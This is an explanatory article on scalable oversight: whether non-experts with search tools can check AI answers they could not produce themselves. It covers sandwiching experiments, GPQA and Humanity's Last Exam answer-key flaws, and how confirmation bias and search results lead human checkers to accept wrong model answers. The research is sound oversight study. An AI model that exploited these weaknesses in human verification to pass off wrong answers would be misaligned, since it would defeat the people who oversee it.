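# What non-experts with search tools can and cannot verify about superhuman answers

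## What it means to check an answer you could not have produced

Verification means deciding whether a given answer is correct, and it can be much easier than generation, which means producing the answer. Someone who would never finish a hard sudoku can confirm a completed grid in a minute or two. Researchers call this difference in effort the generation-verification gap. The gap now matters in practice because AI systems answer questions in law, medicine, science and mathematics for people who could not have answered them. A superhuman answer is one that the person judging it could not have produced. In the strong sense of the term, no human expert could have produced it either.

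Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to check answers they could not have produced. One question gives the English sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" and two translations into Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers. The translations differ only in one word, which is *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. Before doing any research, the participant reads a reply from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The reply goes through the sentence phrase by phrase, translates *klaku* as crying and *krixa* as screaming, and concludes that *klaku* is correct. The participant knows only that the model is usually right, and has a browser and about twenty minutes.

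The participant will probably find a Lojban dictionary early in those twenty minutes. If its entries match the glosses, the participant has confirmed the part of the answer that the reply explained, but still cannot tell whether a fluent speaker would object to something else.

### Four different tasks

Studies of verification often mix four tasks. In one, a person answers the question without seeing a model's reply. This measures how well the person can produce an answer, even when they have a search engine, and it mostly serves as a point of comparison.

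A person can also choose between two answers, one of which must be right. The Lojban question has this form, which makes it easier because the person can ignore everything the two translations share and check only *klaku* and *krixa*. Random guessing gets half of such questions right on average, and rejecting one answer means choosing the other.

Judging a single answer is a different task, because a participant who saw only the *klaku* translation would have to question every word and the grammar. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave hundreds of online workers a similar task, judging single sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models. The researchers scored each verdict as "accurate" or "inaccurate".

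A person can also judge one answer with help, usually from another AI system that searches, criticises or offers its own verdict. Jain and colleagues found that people over-relied on the assistant when it displayed its verdicts and confidence scores, meaning that they did worse with it than without it on the items it got wrong. Search results and quoted evidence alone did not have that effect.

Scores from these tasks are not directly comparable because, except on two-choice questions, people can spot an error without being able to correct it. For example, someone can be sure that a translation is wrong but have no idea what the right one would be. A researcher scoring verdicts would count this as a success, but one scoring final answers would count it as a failure.

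### Who does the checking

A lay verifier has no training in the answer's field or a related one. An adjacent expert, such as a chemist reading an answer about contract law, has advanced training in some other field. An expert has training in the answer's field. The labels depend on both the person and the question, so a surgeon is an expert on hernia repair and an adjacent expert on Lojban.

General skill often cannot replace knowledge of a field. Adjacent experts are a good test of this because they know how to read a technical paper and weigh a source. On GPQA, a set of four-choice graduate science questions, people with or working towards doctorates in other subjects got only about a third right, even with full access to the web.

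Lay verifiers in experiments are usually paid online workers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 of them to answer questions unaided, and compared their majority votes with the answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Across eight datasets, ranging from factual lookup to spotting deceptive behaviour, the workers got 49.9% right and the model 68.9%. The workers' own answers could have corrected the model's on only 8.9% of the items, where the workers were right and the model was wrong. The researchers caution that experts might have done quite differently.

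### Stand-ins for superhuman answers

Scoring how well people verify answers requires knowing the right answers, and nobody may know them when the questions are beyond every human expert. Researchers therefore test non-experts on questions that they can't answer themselves but experts can. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

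*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three roles. The non-experts understand what the task asks for but lack the knowledge or skill to do it reliably. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably give correct answers. The experts can tell good work from bad, and they take part only at the end, when they grade what the non-experts achieved. In Cotra's own example, a group with no clinical training tries to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

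Allowing a search engine breaks that last rule, since much of the web is expert writing. It suits the question of what a person with a browser can do, but it also makes the task easier than checking an answer no expert could have produced, for which there may be no page to find. Recchia and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording their legal and surgical questions so that pasting one into a search engine would not bring up the answer.

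Most experimenters simplify further by replacing the experts with questions whose answers they already know. Bowman and colleagues did this, and noted that without experts they could not measure how well an expert would have done with the same model. They also excluded two of their ten participants, who had outscored the model without help, because the sandwich design needs a model that outperforms the non-experts. Some experiments still use all three roles. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model towards a document that matches what the user wants, and the expert takes no part until the document is finished.

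In every version of the stand-in experiment, the wrong answers are mistakes that experts know how to recognise. A system that exceeded the experts might make other kinds of mistakes, which the experiment would not test.

### The deference baseline

The participant with the Lojban question can accept the model's answer without spending any time checking it. Always doing this gives the same accuracy as the model on those questions, which is called the deference baseline. Human checking improves the answers only if it raises accuracy above that baseline. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people who questioned a chatbot scored 71%, while the model alone scored 75%. Bowman and colleagues' participants beat their model by about ten points.

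Experimenters can also change the baseline. In much of the work on consultancy, where one AI system argues for one answer before a human judge, they assign the system the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always defers to the system is then right 50% of the time, so a judge who scores 70% looks useful. If the system were right 90% of the time, a judge who scored 70% would do worse than one who always deferred.

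A judge can catch most of a model's errors and still make its answers less accurate overall. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 90 right. A judge checks them all, rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, and switches to the other option after every rejection. This corrects 6 answers but makes 9 others wrong, leaving 87 right, compared with 90 if the judge had accepted everything.

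The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that a verifier judges correct. For this judge it is 40%. Someone who accepts every answer has a false acceptance rate of 100% but is still 90% accurate here, so high accuracy alone is not evidence that a verifier checked the answers.

If the same judge discards the rejected answers instead of replacing them, 85 answers remain, of which 81 are right. Reliability rises from 90% to about 95%, but 15 questions are left with no answer, including nine the model had got right.

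The general condition takes two lines. Write *p* for the model's accuracy, *w* for the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *r* for the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. If the judge overrides on two-choice questions, the final accuracy is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

where the first term counts right answers left alone and the second counts wrong answers flipped. This exceeds *p* exactly when (1 − *p*)*w* is larger than *pr*, or

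*w* / *r* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the model is right, which are 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%. The judge in the example has a ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, so overriding helps only when the model's accuracy is below six sevenths, about 86%. In other words, overriding helps when most of the answers the judge rejects are wrong, and in the example only 6 of the 15 were. Filtering has a much weaker requirement, because the surviving answers are more reliable than the original ones whenever *w* exceeds *r*, however good the model is.

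Overriding a model's answer is even harder to justify on open-ended questions, because a judge who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. If the model is right with probability *p* and the judge finds the right answer a fraction *c* of the time after rejecting a wrong one, overriding improves accuracy only when the judge rejects wrong answers more than *p* / ((1 − *p*)*c*) times as often as right ones. For a model with 90% accuracy and a judge who finds the right answer three times in ten, that threshold is 30.

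In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) built a closely related model from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. They applied it to more than 41,000 two-way decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When a person's first judgment differed from the AI's, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to reject advice when it was wrong. In those disagreements the AI was right about 1.6 times as often as it was wrong, so on these averages people would have made more correct decisions by siding with the AI every time. They rejected advice too often, whereas much of the worry about AI advice is that people accept it too readily.

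### What happens as models improve

The table keeps the judge from the example (60% of wrong answers rejected, 10% of right ones) and changes only the model.

| Model's accuracy (deference baseline) | Ratio *w*/*r* needed | Accuracy if the judge overrides | Reliability of answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 82.5% | 87.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 87.0% | 95.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.5% | 97.7% |
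| 99% | 99 | 89.7% | 99.6% |

The judge adds 7.5 points when paired with the weakest model but subtracts more than nine when paired with the strongest. To break even with a model that is right 99% of the time while still catching 60% of its errors, the judge could wrongly reject only one in 165 right answers. At that accuracy, the judge still catches errors, but about 94 of every 100 answers it rejects are right.

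Real judges' ability to catch errors would change as the answers they check became more accurate. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people search images for a T among L-like shapes while a mock detector drew boxes around what it had supposedly found. The researchers varied the detector's accuracy from 50% to 95%, and people became less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high. This fits the prevalence effect, psychologists' term for people's tendency to miss more of whatever is rare. Adding checkers may not solve the problem, because, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains, people who see the same low rate of a target tend to miss the same ones.

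A judge who rejects fewer answers also rejects fewer right ones, so the ratio *w*/*r* need not fall. Someone who overrules the model only after finding a source that flatly contradicts it might achieve even a ratio above 99. But such a judge accepts most of the model's errors, and when the model is already 99% accurate, overruling it can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

That also leaves checkers little reason to try hard. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if checkers' pay depends only on the accuracy of what they hand in, the cost of keeping them working grows without limit as the model nears perfection. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), workers who overrate an AI system reduce their effort too fast, so over some range a more capable system gives worse joint results. Workers who judge the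 system accurately do better as it improves. Both results concern idealised workers, but the behaviour they assume is plausible.

One way round the rising bar is to have people check only the answers where *p* is low. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7% of sentences overall, which sets a bar of about 7. On the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where it was least confident, it was right on 60.5%, which lowers the bar to about 1.5. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy. But this works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried the same kind of routing with GPT-5-mini and gained 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a study of that size. On their three datasets about deception, the model's confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

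## Graduate science questions that searching did not solve

GPQA is a set of four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, described in its subtitle as "graduate-level". The name stands for "Google-proof" question answering. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) wanted questions that specialists could answer but other highly educated people could not, even with full access to the web. They intended the set partly for sandwiching experiments.

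### Building the question set

The researchers hired 61 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork, who all had or were working towards a doctorate. Each wrote questions in their own field and explained the right answer. A second expert in that field then tried the question, read the explanation and suggested changes. The writer revised the question once, and another expert tried the new version. Finally, three contractors from other fields attempted it. The researchers call these three non-experts, though they were experts in adjacent fields.

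The adjacent experts could use any website except ChatGPT and other AI assistants. They could take as long as they liked, and spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question. They earned a bonus for each right answer. Writers earned bonuses when experts got their questions right and also when the adjacent experts got them wrong. In a later post on an NYU site, Rein put average pay at almost $100 an hour and the total cost at about $120,000.

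Non-experts with search tools answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Experts answered 65% correctly. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question writer, the expert later described making a mistake. Discounting those cases raises the experts' score to 74%. That correction may be generous to the question writers, since an expert who has just read a confident explanation might concede too easily.

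The last column below estimates how many answers the adjacent experts knew, on the crude assumption that they either knew an answer or guessed at random.

| Subject | Questions | Experts | Adjacent experts | Known by adjacent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 105 | 66.7% | 43.2% | 24% |
| Physics | 227 | 57.3% | 32.5% | 10% |
| Chemistry | 214 | 72.0% | 31.4% | 9% |

The estimate for the whole set is 12%. Biology may have been easier because more of its questions depend on facts that someone has written down.

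### A question that search makes harder

One of the examples in *GPQA* concerns a depolarizing channel, a standard description of noise acting on a qubit (the quantum version of a bit). The question gives four "Kraus operators", which together describe what the noise does. Their weights are √(1 − 3*p*/4) for leaving the qubit alone and √(*p*/4) for each of three kinds of error, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, where *p* is the strength of the noise. If ρ is the qubit's state beforehand, what is its state afterwards? Two of the options are

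(1 − *p*)ρ + (*p*/3)(*X*ρ*X* + *Y*ρ*Y* + *Z*ρ*Z*)

(1 − *p*)ρ + (*p*/4)(*X*ρ*X* + *Y*ρ*Y* + *Z*ρ*Z*)

and the other two resemble the first but have ρ² in place of some or all of the ρs.

A search quickly turns up the rule for combining Kraus operators. Applying it gives (1 − 3*p*/4)ρ + (*p*/4)(*X*ρ*X* + *Y*ρ*Y* + *Z*ρ*Z*), which is not among the options. The second option is wrong, although it looks closest because it also contains *p*/4. Its weights add up to 1 − *p*/4, and they must add up to 1 to preserve total probability. The options with ρ² fail because a quantum channel must be linear in ρ. That leaves the first option, even though the operators as written in the question don't produce it. The question's writer seems to have mixed two conventions for *p*.

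A searcher can look up every term correctly and still choose the wrong option, because the right choice depends on two requirements that are not stated in the question. One of the experts also had trouble with it, and said afterwards that a solver's first impulse is "to launch through the calculations" when elimination would have worked. The other expert objected to the wording because channels have Kraus operators and states do not, but the only round of revision was already over, so the wording was not changed.

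But once someone points out that the weights must add up to 1, a person who knows school algebra can reject the second option in seconds.

### What the 34% measures

The adjacent experts had to answer the questions themselves, not judge a proposed answer. A proposed answer with its reasoning gives a non-expert specific steps to look up, which might help a great deal (a later section covers experiments of that kind), but it can also mislead. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid experts to write solutions to GPQA questions that argued for a wrong option, and asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search. They tested these solutions on language models, not people. Non-experts might therefore do better or worse than 34% at verifying answers to the same questions.

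The 34% score probably overstates what members of the public could do unaided, because the people who got it were trained scientists. Random guessing would score 25%, though, so there isn't much room for the public to do worse.

Question selection also complicates these results, because GPQA comes in three versions. The abstract of *GPQA* describes 448 questions, but the 65% and 34% figures come from the larger "extended" set, which the researchers had not yet filtered.

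| Version | Questions | Experts who had to be right | Adjacent experts allowed to be right | Expert score | Adjacent-expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 546 | no rule | no rule | 65% | 34% |
| Main | 448 | at least 1 of 2 | at most 2 of 3 | 72% | 30% |
| Diamond | 198 | both, or one if the other admitted a clear mistake | at most 1 of 3 | 81% | 22% |

Non-expert failure was thus a selection criterion for the main and Diamond sets, but not for the extended set. On Diamond, the version that AI companies usually report, the adjacent experts could not have scored above 33%, whatever they knew. Three people guessing at random would score about 17% on the questions that survived this filter, so the adjacent experts' 22% doesn't mean that searching made them do worse than chance. The experts' 81% also results from the selection rule, and would have been 100% if every Diamond question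 had required two correct expert answers.

The extended set does not entirely avoid this problem, because its writers had a financial incentive to find questions that people from other fields would get wrong. The 34% comes from questions designed to resist search, so it is little evidence of how often an ordinary science question would.

### When the answer key is wrong

These scores all treat the question writer's answer as correct. Rein writes in an NYU post that some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes, and that between 74% and 100% are sound, most likely near the top of that range. Recchia and colleagues had a new group of experts, most with doctorates in the relevant field, review Diamond, and they marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable. LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions are flawed.

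Humanity's Last Exam has a much less reliable answer key. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected the exam's 2,500 questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. Each question first went to several leading AI models and advanced only if they failed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and human reviewers chose among those. But the reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if this would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

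Questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to pass a filter like this. If the writer is wrong and the model is right, their answers disagree, and the organisers count the model as having failed. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 3% had wrong keys. Nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass, making up about 16% of the 13,000 that did.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used human experts and its own tools to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, but only five atoms of it have ever existed, and it would probably be a solid. According to another answer, staff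 have one hour to use an opened single-dose ampoule in a sterile environment. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials, and concluded that staff should use an ampoule immediately. Slides on a California government website can give the impression that the limit covers both, so a web search could seem to confirm the wrong answer.

The organisers responded with their own review. Phan and colleagues report that experts disputed 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If a single dissenting expert could flag a question, the 18% would become 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the disagreement with FutureHouse is therefore about how many experts have to object. The organisers add that this much dispute is normal in difficult fields, and that physicians often differ over complex cases. That is true,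 but they had advertised every answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. They have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep revising.

In a larger audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The defects included faulty explanations and formatting errors, so a question that did not pass unchanged did not necessarily have a wrong answer. On the items where the question or answer was wrong, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points after the repairs. The researchers take this as evidence that the repairs were good, but AI models had also helped to find the errors and suggest the fixes, which weakens that evidence.

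Choosing questions that models fail seems to cause the same problem in medicine. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues picked 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Two clinicians then answered each question after seeing GPT-4's reasoning. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer. Some of those official answers may be wrong, and some may reflect American practice, while most of the clinicians knew British practice. GPT-4's reasoning may also have swayed them. One clinician, who answered the whole set, agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149 questions, but on only 58% after the researchers disclosed that it did badly on this set. The clinicians who gave the second opinions showed no such change.

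Math benchmarks contain errors too. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard math questions, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Having experts recheck every benchmark question is too expensive, so *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses statistics to choose which ones they should check first. Its method flags questions on which models' right and wrong answers don't fit their scores on the rest of the test. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were defective.

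Even a small error rate in the answer key can badly distort a study of verification. If a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the key is wrong on 35 questions at random, the experimenter will mark about 82 answers as wrong, but about 33 of those will be right. A perfect verifier would accept all 33, and the experimenter would record a false acceptance rate of 40%.

### Models that outscore the experts

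GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and letting it search the web barely helped. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a top score of 96.4%, from an October run of Gemini 4 Argon. A low score can reflect refusals to answer rather than gaps in knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falls from 93% to 56% if refusals count as failures.

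Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". A score of 95.45% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond means nine misses, and the experts who rechecked that set doubted seven of its questions. Most of those misses could therefore be mistakes in the answer key. Rein anticipated this, arguing that once models pass the rate at which experts agree, further gains increasingly come from predicting the mistakes question writers make.

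The models now clearly outscore the individual experts who tried these questions, even allowing for a few errors in the answer key. Their answers are still not superhuman in the strong sense, because a human expert wrote each question and knew the answer. But GPQA no longer suits the sandwiching experiments it was designed for, unless the experimenters use an older model or deliberately supply wrong answers.

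Working out the answer independently is also an unreliable way to check a model that is usually right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a checker rejects its answer whenever their own is different. An expert in an adjacent field who gets 34% right, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other options, would reject 78% of the model's wrong answers but also 66% of its right ones. Wrong answers would be only 1.2 times as likely to be rejected as right ones, and they would need to be at least 19 times as likely to justify overriding the model. For an expert who gets 81% right, the ratio is about 5, still far too low.

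Agreement is more useful than disagreement here, at least when the checker is an expert. If the model and the checker make mistakes independently, the answers on which an expert agrees with the model are 99.6% reliable and make up 77% of the total. Agreement from the adjacent expert raises reliability only from 95% to about 97%, and leaves two thirds of the questions without an agreed answer.

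## Researching a model's answer on the web

A checker can question the model about its answer or look up its claims, instead of working out their own answer and comparing the two. Bowman and colleagues tested questioning in 2022 with an assistant from the AI company Anthropic. People who questioned the assistant, which was far weaker than current models, did better than it did alone.

### Questioning the model

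Participants answered four-choice questions from MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests how well people have understood stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story, so they had to ask the model about it. The table gives the average accuracy of the four people whose results counted on each task.

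| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Access to the model also made people more confident, often too confident. When the participants' pooled vote on an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

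Participants wrote in their notes that on MMLU they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked for them in the story.

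These tactics sometimes failed. One question was which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. In separate conversations, a participant asked the model whether it was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The model replied "false" both times, so the participant chose democratic, but the right answer was authoritarian.

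Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. QuALITY showed no such difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, since harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

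But a rough calculation supports their explanation. Suppose people either knew an MMLU answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they kept those and accepted the model's answer to everything else, and the model was right 57.2% of the time there too, they would score 75.6%. They scored 75.4%. Such a close match is partly luck, because people don't always know what they know, and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. Still, the participants could have got this result without being able to spot the model's errors.

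The same calculation for QuALITY predicts 72%, nearly five points below what people achieved. They may have done better because they could check the model's quotations against the story.

Answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest works only if you know things that the model gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that people would know little about. They recruited 192 online workers, who each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants could question the model but not search the web. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, and their instructions included the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

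Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, 192 in total, and participants answered 72 of these (38%) correctly. Given their overall score, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Because the model was right three times out of four, they would have had to be more than three times as likely for overriding it to score higher than the model alone.

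Even the 38% overstates how often participants caught errors. The researchers read all 72 conversations and found that GPT-3.5 had argued for the right answer in 20 of them. In another 40, the participant had led the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Most of the remaining 12 were lucky guesses or data-entry mistakes. Questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's errors. It would expose fewer if the model were consistently wrong, as it was about authoritarian leadership.

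Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. This is a single-round version of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers. These participants were less likely to move towards the model's answer, and did better than the others when that answer was wrong. Overall, they scored 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no reliable benefit. The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

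### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment had seven minutes with a chatbot and no outside sources, which gave them little chance to check anything. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They hired 106 UK freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task conscientiously. Each freelancer answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and earned $17.50 a question.

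For each question, participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and set the slider again. After that they recorded their screens while researching the question online for about twenty minutes, without using chatbots, and set the slider a final time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

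Half of the participants also received six research questions per problem that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then research | 73% | 6 points |
| Research alone (ten people) | 73% | 12 points |
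| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |

The AI-written research questions did not help. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them scored slightly lower than those who did not (72% against 74%). The researchers then added a $15 bonus for each right answer, and among the remaining 39 participants the two groups scored about the same. One reason may be that many of the research questions were poor. Experts reviewed the ones written for the twelve problems GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only about 40% of them (4 of 18 for Lojban) likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

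People who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to the deference baseline of 75%, so most of them probably kept most of its answers. The scores of the ten people who researched alone varied much more. The two lowest were 50% and 58%, and the two highest were 88% and 90%, both better than the scores of all 106 people in the main experiment.

If seeing GPT-4's answers made no difference to scores, the chance that the top two of all 116 people would both come from that group of ten would be less than 1%. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not assign people to the group at random, and a pattern noticed afterwards looks more striking than one predicted in advance. But it is consistent with GPT-4's answers helping people who are weak at research and holding back those who are strong at it.

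The top score also shows that the web contained more useful information than most participants found. To get 43 questions right, the top scorer must have correctly answered at least seven of the twelve that GPT-4 missed. Some of those answers could have been lucky guesses, but a person relying on luck would not also get nearly all the other questions right. So at least one person with a browser could work out several answers that GPT-4 got wrong. That person may not have been a lay verifier on every question, because some participants had worked or trained in medicine or law.

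Recchia and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to work like the two best researchers by training it on 72 of their recorded searches. It then answered new questions no better than when asked directly. The team also tried an automated method that split a model's answer into separate facts, searched for each one and then asked a model for an overall verdict, but this did not improve accuracy either.

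### How true details support a wrong answer

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it on the web than they had been after just reading it. This happened even when the answer was wrong, and even when they could earn $15 for getting the question right. Over the whole process of reading and research, though, they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones.

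Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits existing beliefs. They suggest that participants became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

The Lojban question about crying at a funeral shows how this could happen. GPT-4's reply contains four claims that a person could look up:

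- *ca lo mronunsla mi* means "At the funeral, I"
- *lo ka ... ku po'o kakne* means "can only ..."
- *klaku* means "cry"
- *krixa* means "scream"

The first two phrases appear in both translations, so confirming their meaning doesn't help determine which translation is better. Yet in two of its six research questions, GPT-4 told participants to check those phrases, and it rated the checks "medium priority".

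In one of the screen recordings, a participant searches instead for the right thing, the two words that differ, *klaku* and *krixa*. The results include a dictionary that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling, and a Wiktionary page that traces *klaku* to words in other languages, including the English "cry". Since "cry" can mean either weeping or shouting, the searcher still has to work out that at a funeral it probably means weeping.

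How much a finding should change someone's confidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if the answer is right) / (chance of the finding if it is wrong)

A participant who knows that the model is right three times out of four should start with odds of 3 to 1 that its answer is right. Confirming a phrase that both translations share should barely change these odds, because the phrase would mean the same thing whichever translation was better. It is only slight evidence that GPT-4 knows some Lojban. If the participant instead treats every confirmed detail as twice as likely if the answer is right, three such details raise the odds to 24 to 1 and the participant's confidence from 75% to 96%, even though all three details can be true when the answer is wrong.

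More capable models could make this problem worse, because their wrong answers may contain fewer false statements. For example, an answer to a legal question can quote the right rule and describe the facts correctly but misapply the rule. Someone who looks up the rule will find that it is real.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The slider settings show that confidence rose during the research, but not why. Some participants may have become more confident because they had spent twenty minutes on the question, and others may have found a page with the same mistake. AI judges seem to have a similar weakness. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that a false note attributed to an expert could make an AI judge abandon a correct verdict, even after it had gathered decisive evidence itself.

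### When search results repeat the error

A web search can also increase confidence in a false claim by turning up other pages that repeat it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues studied this with news stories in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021, using popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. In most of the experiments, participants judged an article within two or three days of its publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

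The first experiment had 3,006 participants. The researchers encouraged some of them to search online before judging whether articles were true. Participants who were not encouraged to search judged false or misleading articles to be true about 30% of the time. Encouraging participants to search raised this rate by 5.7 percentage points.

In another experiment, the same people judged an article before and after searching, and the share who believed a false article rose by 7.1 percentage points. Of those who had first called it false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had first called it true changed to false. The researchers repeated this with new participants several months later, after fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections, and the rise was 6.6 points. For articles about COVID-19, the rise was 6.7 points.

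In the final experiment, participants in the search group had to use Google before giving a verdict, and a browser extension collected their search results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. When people searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among those whose results all came from highly reliable sites.

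The results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches brought up an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable sites are unlikely to use. An unreliable site came up in 63% of searches for "engineered famine" but in none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered". Aslett and colleagues call such gaps in reliable coverage "data voids".

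Low-quality results may not be the whole explanation, because people chose their own search terms. Those who pasted in headlines tended to have lower digital literacy and might have been easier to persuade regardless of what they found. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence is not causal. The correct verdicts were also uncertain in some cases, because the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other.

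Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the opening experiment and 15 points in the final one, so part of the effect may be that searching makes people more inclined to believe whatever they check. This would often look like an improvement. On the opening experiment's figures, searching adds more belief in true articles than in false ones unless over 56% of the articles are false. Similarly, if a model is right three times out of four, someone who becomes more confident in all its answers will usually be moving in the right direction, without having learned to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

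Searching can also reduce belief in false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and found both the speakers and the content less credible after searching the internet. Aslett and colleagues found the opposite effect with articles that were also about COVID-19, so the subject can't explain the difference. Perhaps people found better sources on the claims in the videos than on newly published articles.

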